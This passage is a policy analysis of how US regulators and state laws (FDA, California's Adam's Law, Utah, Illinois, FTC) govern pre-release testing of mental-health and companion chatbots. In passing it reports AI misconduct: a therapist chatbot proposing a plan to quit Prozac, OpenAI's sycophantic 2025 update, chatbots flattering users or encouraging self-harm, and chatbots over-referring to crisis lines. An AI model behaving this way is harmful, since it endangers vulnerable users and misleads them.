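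The committee's doubts apply to one of the most encouraging trials in the field, a randomized trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapist built by Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth. Jacobson reported strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorders, but the control group was on a waiting list. The researchers also monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial does not show how safe Therabot would be without that supervision. At the same meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment.

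The FDA then asked what would change if the maker sold the chatbot without a prescription. Members thought this much riskier. For people already diagnosed, they would consider it only if the case was mild, the evidence was as strong as for supervised use, and there was a reliable way to verify the diagnosis. A version that diagnosed depression by itself would have to agree closely with clinicians and rule out other illnesses, which members did not think current AI could do reliably. They saw the greatest danger in a product that diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness.

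For patients aged 21 or younger, the committee wanted a much higher standard of evidence, even for prescribed use. It called for large, well-controlled trials with child specialists, continuous clinician oversight, limits on use, and versions suited to each stage of development. Members were strongly uncomfortable with children using such a product without a prescription or a clinician's involvement. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, would bar young people from autonomous AI therapy until it had proved safe and effective in adults.

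The committee can only advise the FDA, and its discussion did not cover general assistants, so a teenager who asks one for help with depression gets none of these protections.

### Two measures of risk

The FDA published its discussion paper on 18 August 2026. It covers all generative AI devices and rates the risk of each function on two axes.

One axis measures how independently the function acts. The least independent functions provide information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. Functions that tell the user to do something specific, such as seek emergency care, rank higher. Functions that act under a clinician's supervision rank higher still, and those that act alone rank highest. The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

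Innolitics reports several of the paper's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice about whether to go to the hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high, even though the software only provides information. An autonomous system that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

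The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a chatbot's rating. It may also rate advice to patients higher than the same advice to professionals, because patients are less able to check it. The agency would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop. Character.AI's therapist character first urged caution about quitting Prozac but later proposed a plan for doing so, and a rating based on its first answer would have been too low.

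*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to an established international standard for device safety, which considers both the probability and the severity of harm. More autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm.

Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three device classes. The invented app Linden would probably rank fairly high, since it directs the behaviour of depressed patients and could miss a suicidal crisis, but its maker could not tell from the paper whether the app needed a randomized trial.

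### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

Under the FDA's proposed approach, a device would first go through benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation. The agency would adjust the amount of each to the device's risk. Doctors are assessed in a similar way, taking exams and practising under supervision before they work alone.

The benchmarks could cover ten elements: three on safety, four on clinical skill, two on reliability across situations and groups of patients, and one on the behavior of systems that carry out tasks on their own. A device could lose marks for sending too many or too few people to hospital, or for refusing reasonable questions. A chatbot that displayed a crisis line after every sad remark would score badly on these benchmarks, although it could pass the Youth AI Safety Institute's standard for detecting crises.

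The FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare scores across applications. It recognizes that a model may have seen public test cases during training, and that the cases may become too easy or may not represent real patients. An AI program could grade the answers if it met the same standards of independence as a human expert.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms. For Linden, they might look like this:

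- **Retrospective evaluation:** Linden answers messages that real patients wrote in the past, and researchers assess its replies.
- **Shadow deployment:** Linden writes replies during real care, but neither the patients nor their clinicians see them.
- **Standardized patients:** trained actors talk to Linden while playing people with depression.
- **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge Linden's performance on real cases.
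- **Prospective study:** patients use Linden, and researchers follow what happens to them.

The first three cannot show whether Linden makes depressed people better or worse. The committee wanted clinical trials for a product of this kind, but the paper is more flexible. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA does not suggest that every generative AI device would need a prospective trial.

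A maker also needs a standard for judging replies that have no single correct answer. The FDA suggests comparing them with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the performance of a median clinician. Lenz argues that the agency has skipped an earlier step, because its paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for software whose outputs vary. Makers normally derive their pass marks from those requirements.

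### The model inside the device

Many of these devices will rely on a foundation model, a large general model that another company developed. The device's maker may know little about how that company trained it. The paper raises the idea of a voluntary master file, in which a developer could confidentially give the FDA details of the model's training data, safeguards and known failures in healthcare, along with a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own FDA applications.

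Filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. The FDA asks what would make the scheme useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". If OpenAI supplied Linden's model, it could decline to file, and Linden's maker would still have to do the testing.

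### How much can wait until after release?

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the device closely afterward. Monitoring could involve repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right about rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 300 users has a 26% chance of including at least one case. Among 100,000 users after release, there would be about 100 cases to find.

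But those 100 people would already have been harmed. Abrams told the committee in 2025 that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and that before release it should examine the risk of changing behaviour. He also warned that companies might use an authorization to defend themselves against people their products had harmed. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with systems that change constantly.

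Lenz notes that the FDA's existing guidance allows it to authorize other devices while leaving some questions about effectiveness for later data, but that the agency has been reluctant to do so. She thinks the ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers, while those for testing before sale appear to fit existing procedures.

The discussion paper does not change a maker's present duties, because it is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. According to the FDA, the paper also does not set out the evidence the agency expects in applications. Formal policy may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue key guidance until years later.

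The FDA received more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). Business groups generally accepted oversight but wanted it to be flexible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both device makers and developers of foundation models, supports the two axes in principle but wants the FDA to refine them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It also wants the agency not to call software a "device" unless it meets the legal definition, which would exclude most general assistants.

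ATA Action, a telehealth group, asked the FDA to hold manufacturers accountable and to set up joint federal and state "sandboxes", where companies could try products under supervision. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that the group also wants companies to be able to agree on updates with the FDA in advance. Patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, according to MedTech Dive.

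### TEMPO

The FDA is letting a few companies supply devices before it has authorized them, through a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). The pilot began accepting statements of interest in January 2026. It works with ACCESS, a Medicare programme that makes recurring payments to organizations for managing chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety.

The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires that a device support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision and not pose a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It may decline to enforce the premarket authorization requirement for these manufacturers, along with its rules on experimental devices, informed consent and ethics review. Patients have some protection through Medicare, because healthcare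 organizations that use a TEMPO device must obtain enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

A manufacturer cannot use the pilot to sell its device for the same medical purpose outside ACCESS. The manufacturer must collect and report patient data, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorization eventually. The agency suggests that candidates submit safety data, reasons to expect a benefit, performance goals and a plan for analysing the results. Its list does not mention a control group. Depression often improves with time, so data from treated patients alone could overstate a chatbot's benefit.

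The FDA announced Dexcom as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot on 22 July 2026. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) describes Dexcom's glucose programme as offering "AI insights" and warns that the agency has not yet evaluated how effective devices in the pilot are for the uses the pilot covers. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. SonderMind is making an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, Cadence has a tool for adjusting blood pressure medication, and Limbic is developing an AI voice therapist called Unpacked.

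Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* reports that Unpacked and Dexcom's programme use generative AI. It describes Cadence's product as algorithm-driven and SonderMind's as an addition to other care. Of the four, Unpacked is closest to the chatbot the committee discussed. It delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by voice to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety, although committee members had been more comfortable with treating mild symptoms. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient, which is consistent with the committee's advice to start under supervision.

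When the FDA admits a product to TEMPO, it decides not to enforce certain rules, so Unpacked does not have FDA authorization. The agency had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health when the committee met in November 2025. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page from an app company, still found none among the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list on 29 September 2026. The FDA had cleared Motivista, a prescription digital treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia, in July 2026, but it is not a conversational AI.

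### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

After a device is cleared, its maker generally needs to file a new application for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Repeated applications would be slow for a chatbot maker that wants to improve its product every month. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future updates along with the original device. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorized them.

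Linden's plan might allow its maker to retrain the app to recognize more slang for self-harm. The maker could promise to run every new version on 1,000 test conversations that contain signs of danger, and to release it only if it misses those signs in no more than 10 and does no worse on ordinary conversations. The maker could not use the plan to start diagnosing anxiety, because that would change Linden's intended use.

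A plan is harder to follow when another company controls the model. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes. In 2024 it asked the FDA whether repeating a test nightly would be enough to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model. A maker with a fixed version may still have to switch versions if the developer retires it. Lenz adds that performance can drift without a distinct update, whereas the FDA's quality rules call for new checks after release when a maker changes the design.

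Jacobson suggested to the committee that developers keep testing their own products while the FDA audits how they do it. The agency would then not have to test products continuously, but a company could follow its testing plan and still release a harmful update if the plan measured the wrong things, as OpenAI's tests did before its sycophantic update of April 2025.

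## What do American state laws require before a chatbot is released?

Federal medical device law does not cover a general assistant or companion app if its maker claims no medical purpose. From 1 July 2027, California's SB 1119 will require companies to assess many of these products for risks to children before releasing them. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 and whose parents have sued OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's safety online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

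### Which companies does Adam's Law cover?

The law applies to "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. It uses the state's existing definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what the product can do rather than how the company markets it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Companion chatbots* (2026), names ChatGPT and Gemini as products that can be companion chatbots. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters, stand-alone voice assistants, chatbots that colleges offer only for education, and chatbots that employers offer only to their own workers.

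Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. On phones and computers, they will rely mainly on an age bracket that the operating system sends to the app. An operator that identifies minors and keeps them out does not have to conduct a risk assessment and only has to publish a description of how it does so. Osier, the hypothetical companion app for lonely adults, could therefore launch without a risk assessment if it kept minors out.

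The wording is less clear about an operator that treats every user as a child. The assessment duty covers an operator "who allows child users once age has been determined", and this operator has not determined anyone's age. A court would probably apply the duty anyway, since otherwise a company could avoid it by not checking its users' ages.

### What must the company do before release?

The operator must perform and document a "comprehensive risk assessment" of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot's design, configuration and operation with respect to children before making it available. The enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), lists four covered harms that a child's use of the chatbot might cause. The examples and methods in this table are illustrations and do not come from the law.

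| Covered harm | Example | How a company could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm | The chatbot encourages a 14-year-old to starve herself | Simulated conversations with children at risk |
| Severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child | A boy becomes so attached to the chatbot that he stops seeing friends | A study that follows users for weeks |
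| A highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy | The company exposes a child's sexual confessions | A review of how the company handles data |
| Unlawful discrimination | The chatbot gives a disabled child worse help | Pairs of messages that differ only in the disability |

The words "to a reasonable child" could exclude some of the worst cases. If a chatbot deepened the delusions of a teenager who was developing psychosis but was harmless to most others, its operator could argue that a reasonable child would not have been harmed. That argument would not work if the delusions led to a foreseeable physical injury, because the first category does not include those words.

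The assessment must summarize the results of the operator's evaluations and describe its methods. It must cite the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted, describe any evaluations that do not rely on public benchmarks, and identify any outside experts who helped develop new methods. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify not doing anything else. The law does not define a good justification, but cost alone would be a weak one because a test like VERA-MH is cheap to run.

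The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. Suppose an evaluation shows that a chatbot misses 20% of clear suicidal disclosures, and a new filter reduces that to 10%. The operator can release the chatbot if this reduction counts as reasonable mitigation. The law doesn't set a maximum miss rate, and no regulator has to approve the result. The operator doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to the state. It only has to publish a child safety policy that describes its protections at a high level.

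One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots. That would help a platform with many similar characters, but a company could group products that behave differently with children. An operator may reuse an assessment it made for another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar.

Chatbots already on the market before 1 July 2027, such as ChatGPT for Teens, will need an assessment only when their companies release a substantially modified version on or after that date. Companies update these products often, so most will probably not stay exempt for long. But a company with a risky feature almost ready in June 2027 would have a reason to release it before July to avoid the assessment.

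### Does "any evaluation" mean that a company must test?

The law requires the assessment to contain "a summary of the results of any evaluation of each covered harm". An operator that ran no evaluations could argue that it has no results to summarize, because in ordinary English a demand for the results of "any" evaluation does not require the operator to run one.

Other parts of the law support that reading. Every two years, operators must "test the interface design" with representative samples of children and parents, which shows that legislators could plainly require a test when they wanted one. An earlier version of the bill also called the document containing the benchmark justification an "evaluation transparency report", which suggests that the drafters may have been thinking of a report on tests a company had chosen to run.

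The stronger reading is that an operator must do some evaluation. A risk assessment that evaluated nothing would hardly be comprehensive, and the operator must describe its "methodology for evaluating covered harms", which implies that it has one. If evaluation were optional, an operator that ran one public benchmark would oddly have to explain why it did no more, while an operator that ran none would not have to explain anything. Auditors must also report on the testing that operators did to check whether their mitigations worked.

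The law probably requires some evaluation of each harm, but it doesn't define "evaluation", so it might not require anyone to converse with the chatbot. A company could ask three child psychologists to discuss the design, write down their concerns and call that an evaluation of emotional harm. A score for the underlying model would be weaker evidence of compliance, since the assessment has to address the chatbot's own configuration and operation. No court has yet interpreted the wording, and the duty does not begin until July 2027.

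A company that skipped the assessment altogether would break the law under any interpretation. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a negligent omission affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. However, it is unclear which children count as affected when an assessment is missing, and a company would no doubt contest the number. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, which could keep an unassessed chatbot off the market.

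### When are audits due, and who sees them?

A large operator must have its first independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029 or before it first makes a companion chatbot publicly available, whichever is later. A chatbot launched in October 2027 could be in use for more than a year before its first audit, while an operator releasing its first companion chatbot in March 2029 would need an audit before launch. After the first audit, an operator needs another every two years, and also before releasing a substantial modification if its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

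Operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous calendar year are exempt from audits until 2032. That probably exempts most makers of companion apps, but not OpenAI or Google. If Osier's maker admitted 16-year-olds, it would need a risk assessment but not an audit.

The auditor checks whether the operator has set up and followed policies to comply with the law. The operator must provide the necessary documents, but may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor does not have to test the chatbot independently, so a weak but carefully documented evaluation could pass.

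The operator receives the full report and then has 30 business days to send the Attorney General a summary and 90 days to post a high-level summary on its website. The Attorney General can request the full report only "for cause", and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information. The report then stays confidential, although the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law.

The act contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Both set the same deadlines. If AB 1405 does not take effect by then, the version that applies has its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

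### What can families sue over?

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue only over breaches of duties concerning crisis response, safeguards such as usage reminders, default settings, notices that the child is talking to AI, and measures to prevent harmful outputs. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

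Families therefore cannot sue under Adam's Law simply because a company failed to assess or audit its chatbot. But the law also requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, using excessive flattery, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. If a company never checked whether its measures worked, a family could use that in a permitted lawsuit as evidence that they were not reasonable. This may give companies a stronger reason to test than the assessment duty itself.

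The same list bars a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's physical or mental health, unless it is designed for that purpose and regulated both as a medical device and under federal health privacy law. The operator of a general assistant that offered a depressed 15-year-old a course of therapy could therefore violate this rule, even though the FDA does not consider the assistant a medical device.

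Under the enacted text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm may connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. Lecher, by contrast, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Because the text allows either response, a company could comply even if its parental alerts arrived late or not at all, which was the main complaint in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens. But once an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable.

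### An update that adds memory

Fern is an imaginary study assistant for teenagers, made by a company with $2 billion in annual revenue. The company released it in 2028 after a risk assessment and completed its first audit that December. In March 2029 the company wants to let Fern use facts from earlier conversations.

Adding memory would almost certainly be a substantial modification, which the law defines as an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The company would therefore have to assess Fern again. A tester could simulate a 16-year-old who mentions on Monday that she has been skipping meals and asks on Thursday for a light lunch, then compare Fern's replies with memory on and off. With memory on, Fern might treat the messages as a worrying pattern, or it might treat eating less as a goal to support. The *PersistBench* results on memory and sycophancy suggest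 that testers should check carefully for the second outcome.

The law also requires memory to stay off for users under 16 unless a parent turns it on. For those aged 16 and 17, the company can turn memory on by default only if its controls provide "effective guardrails" against weakening Fern's other protections. For example, a control might prevent Fern from using its memory to return to a topic that the company considers high-risk. Families can sue over these default settings, so the company would want evidence that the controls work.

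Whether the company needs another audit before release depends on its own findings. Suppose Fern responds unsafely in 20 of 1,000 test conversations without memory and 30 of 1,000 with it. That looks like an increased risk, so an audit is due. But if a filter reduces the number with memory to 18, the company could argue that the risk has not increased. The law does not specify whether to compare risks before or after mitigation. A company that did not test memory might also have no increase to report, so the audit rule gives companies an incentive to test less thoroughly.

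Companies may also sincerely disagree with outside researchers about memory. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the company's policy chief argues that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognize concerning patterns. OpenAI also told Newsom in a letter that policymakers had tried to preserve "responsible uses of memory". On that view, a careful assessment could find that memory lowers the risk, so no early audit would be required.

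The company's duties also depend on when it releases the update. It could have released the same update on 30 June 2027 without an assessment. In spring 2028, it would have needed an assessment before release but not an audit, because it had not yet completed its first audit.

Some updates are harder to classify. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 added no new feature, and before release the company might have regarded it as a routine improvement in tone. Within days it was clear that the update had changed ChatGPT's behaviour in an important way. An operator has to decide whether a change is material before it knows what users will see, so it may have to test the update to find out whether the law requires an assessment.

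### How the bill became law

California tried a stricter approach in 2025. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of listed harms, including encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. The fear was reasonable, because no number of harmless test conversations could prove that a chatbot was incapable of causing harm.

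Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) that technology companies had successfully lobbied against the bill. Newsom's message gives only his stated reason, and both accounts could be true.

In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in backing a ballot measure that merged their competing proposals. Child safety and civil society groups objected to the measure's content and to a company using a ballot measure to help write its own rules. The sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators then developed two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, from the measure's framework.

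In April, the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) promised that the Attorney General would set auditing standards. The committee's analysis of AB 2023 that month, also titled *Companion chatbots* (2026), describes an assessment that would have covered the likelihood of each harm, differences between age groups, known vulnerabilities of children and data from actual use. SB 1119 still had these features in June, but later amendments changed it considerably.

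| | June 2026 version | Version before the last amendment | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year, starting by 1 July 2027 | By 1 July 2027, then before each new or substantially modified chatbot | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot, from 1 July 2027 |
| General duty to avoid unreasonable risk to minors | No | Yes | No |
| Regular audits | Yearly, once the Attorney General has set standards | At least every two years | Every two years, with the first generally due by 2029 |
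| Attorney General receives | Full audit report | Full audit report | Company's summary, or the full report for cause |
| Families can sue over | Any violation that causes actual harm | Any violation that causes a covered harm | Harm from five groups of breaches |
| Punitive damages for families | Yes | Yes | No |

The general duty would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor. In the earlier example, the chatbot misses 10% of suicidal disclosures after the company adds a filter. A prosecutor could have argued under the general duty that this miss rate was itself unreasonable, however good the assessment was. The enacted law instead requires the prosecutor to show that the company failed to mitigate the risk reasonably or broke one of the specific rules.

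Dropping the annual assessment also left a gap for chatbots that rarely change. A product can become more dangerous because its users change, as when a homework app becomes popular with isolated teenagers who use it for companionship. An annual assessment based on actual use might have identified the new risk. The enacted duty depends on a new release, so it would not apply until the next substantial update.

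Legislators last amended the bill on the Friday before the final vote, narrowing the grounds on which families could sue, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. Citing Politico, Gizmodo also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to speak with Gavin Newsom about the bill the previous week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and it is not clear whether Altman influenced the changes. OpenAI publicly endorsed the bill shortly before it passed on 31 August. The Senate voted 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

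### What companies and child advocates objected to

Most of the published objections concern earlier versions of the bill, and amendments have since addressed some of them. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed annual assessments for each product as impractical. It also argued that making companies disclose internal analyses could discourage candour and invite lawsuits. The enacted law drops the annual requirement and keeps assessments private. Companies may record bad results more honestly if assessments are private, but parents and researchers can't check whether the tests were any good.

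The coalition called the standard of severe psychological harm to a "reasonable child" nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much in age and resilience. Courts often apply reasonableness standards, so they could apply this one in a lawsuit. But it is a poor guide for testers, who have to decide how old the simulated child is and how much distress counts as severe. The June version at least included an instruction for companies to consider different ages and known vulnerabilities.

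TechNet, a technology industry group, argued that outside audits are expensive, expose sensitive information and do not necessarily make products safer than strong internal evaluation does. OpenAI's sycophantic update is a reason to doubt internal evaluation. But an audit under Adam's Law might not have stopped the update, since an auditor could have found that OpenAI had followed its own procedures.

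The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected to the cost of assessments and audits for small companies. Companies below the revenue threshold don't have to pay for audits until 2032. They must still do the assessment, which is reasonable because a small company's chatbot can harm a child as badly as a large one's.

TechNet also complained that fixed limits on use would override the risk assessments meant to tailor protections to each product. The enacted law limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day by default, even if tests show that the chatbot is safe for longer. Research that finds worse behaviour in longer conversations supports some limit, but not these particular numbers. However, a fixed limit makes compliance easy for anyone to check.

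Many child advocates thought Adam's Law too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted it to follow a New York bill that built on AB 1064, and a teachers' union wanted a clear ban on chatbots simulating friendship or affection with children. The bill requires reasonable measures against simulated romance and claims of a special relationship, but its last amendment removed a provision against expressing emotional attachment to a child. A ban on such language would be easier to enforce than a duty to assess emotional harm, because a prosecutor could point to the words in a transcript, but it might also restrict harmless warmth.

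The law adopted Oakland Privacy's recommendation for two-year audit cycles but not its proposal to protect users of every age. That proposal fits the reports of harm better than the law does. Parental controls make little sense for adults, but a risk assessment can cover users of any age.

### What SB 243 requires for adults

California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers users of all ages. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services. The operator must publish details of the protocol but does not have to show before release that it works. Someone injured by a violation can sue.

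TechNet argued that legislators should have waited for evidence from SB 243 before adding new rules. It had a point about the timing, because the law's first annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention are not due until July 2027. But those reports will cover chatbots already in use, so they cannot directly show whether testing before release would help.

TechNet also warned that the two laws would impose conflicting duties. Adam's Law reduces the conflict by repealing SB 243's rules for minors, including break reminders every three hours. The enacted text does not appear to delay that repeal, but most of the new protections do not start until July 2027. If it does not, children could have fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than in 2026.

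### State laws on AI therapy

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws that governors had signed before Adam's Law. Its testing-requirements column includes tests both before and after release, so it cannot be used to count pre-release duties.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, gives companies an incentive to test. It covers generative AI products that suppliers present as providing therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. A supplier accused of practising therapy without a licence can defend itself by showing that it filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy must require testing before release and regularly afterward, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional.

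This comparison with licensed therapists is more demanding than anything in Adam's Law. To make it properly, a company would need to know how often licensed therapists harm similar patients, which benchmarks like SIM-VAIL and K-Bench do not measure. But a company must do the testing only if it wants to use the defence, so it can skip the testing and accept the legal risk. The law also covers adults, unlike Adam's Law.

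Illinois and Nevada ban some AI mental health services. An Illinois law signed in August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and bars professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own. Nevada bars companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* groups Nevada with Utah as states that regulate mental health chatbots. Testing does not exempt a company from either ban, so even an excellent clinical trial would not entitle it to sell an autonomous AI therapist in Illinois. A general assistant that people use for comfort may fall outside the ban without any trial.

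Colorado's 2026 chatbot law, HB 1263, is broader than California's in one respect. Eichen and Leong report that it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, including those that cannot act as companions. Judging by draft rules, largely the same methods of estimating age would satisfy both states. Age estimation would help a company decide which users are children, but it does not test how the chatbot responds to them.

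### Laws about catastrophes

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law covers risks that a single incident, such as a biological attack or an AI system escaping its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also addresses large-scale disasters.

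If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, it would probably not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, because the deaths would not result from a single incident. OpenAI could therefore have to publish its findings on biological weapons when it releases a model in California, but not its assessment of the same product's effects on depressed teenagers. Public summaries of both would let outsiders compare how much effort the company put into each.

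### Lobbying in other states

States kept passing chatbot laws in 2026 even though President Trump had warned them not to regulate AI (Fortune, 2026). In his executive order, he made an exception for state child safety laws, asking Congress not to override them (MultiState, *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*, 2026).

Companies and advocates disagreed over the details of state bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared draft bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026. All six closely resembled an Oregon law but were more favourable to companies. Each limited the legal action that victims could take, and all but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have covered popular chatbots from Google and Meta. The bills also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor.

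Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said lobbyists were supplying legislators with ready-made bills. The bills' similar wording suggests some coordination but does not show who wrote them. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it had not seen a model bill. It also objected that Hawaii's version could force companies to verify users' ages or collect too much data about them.

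The governors of Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho later signed their states' bills, and Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill. Nebraska enacted a different chatbot bill. Transformer had examined drafts, and a source told it that Colorado legislators might remove some of the exemptions. According to Transformer, the bills typically require companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human, prevent outputs that prompt suicidal thoughts, and report referrals to mental health services. A company could tell users and report referrals without testing its chatbot for health harms before release. For the duty to prevent outputs that prompt suicidal thoughts, it would need to test only to be confident that its safeguards worked.

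## Do federal consumer law, Congress or the courts create a duty to test?

Outside medical device law, federal law usually lets a company release a chatbot without testing it for health harms. No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test even for harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out on 30 November 2026. But older, more general laws give companies reasons to test. A company that advertises its chatbot as safe needs evidence for the claim, and a company whose chatbot injures a user may have to explain in court why it didn't test for the danger.

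### When does a safety claim need a test behind it?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Under long-standing FTC policy, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so running the tests after a complaint arrives is too late.

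The evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. If Osier's maker advertised the companion app as "clinically proven to reduce loneliness", it would need a clinical study. If it called Osier "safe for people in crisis", it would need to test how Osier itself responds to people in crisis, and a test score for the underlying model that the company rents would probably not be enough. It could probably call Osier "a friend who is always there" without any testing.

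The FTC applied this rule to a chatbot in 2024, when it accused DoNotPay, the seller of a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A company that advertised an AI therapist as equal to a human one could face the same accusation if it had not tested that claim. But a company can also avoid the rule by making weaker claims, without making its product any safer.

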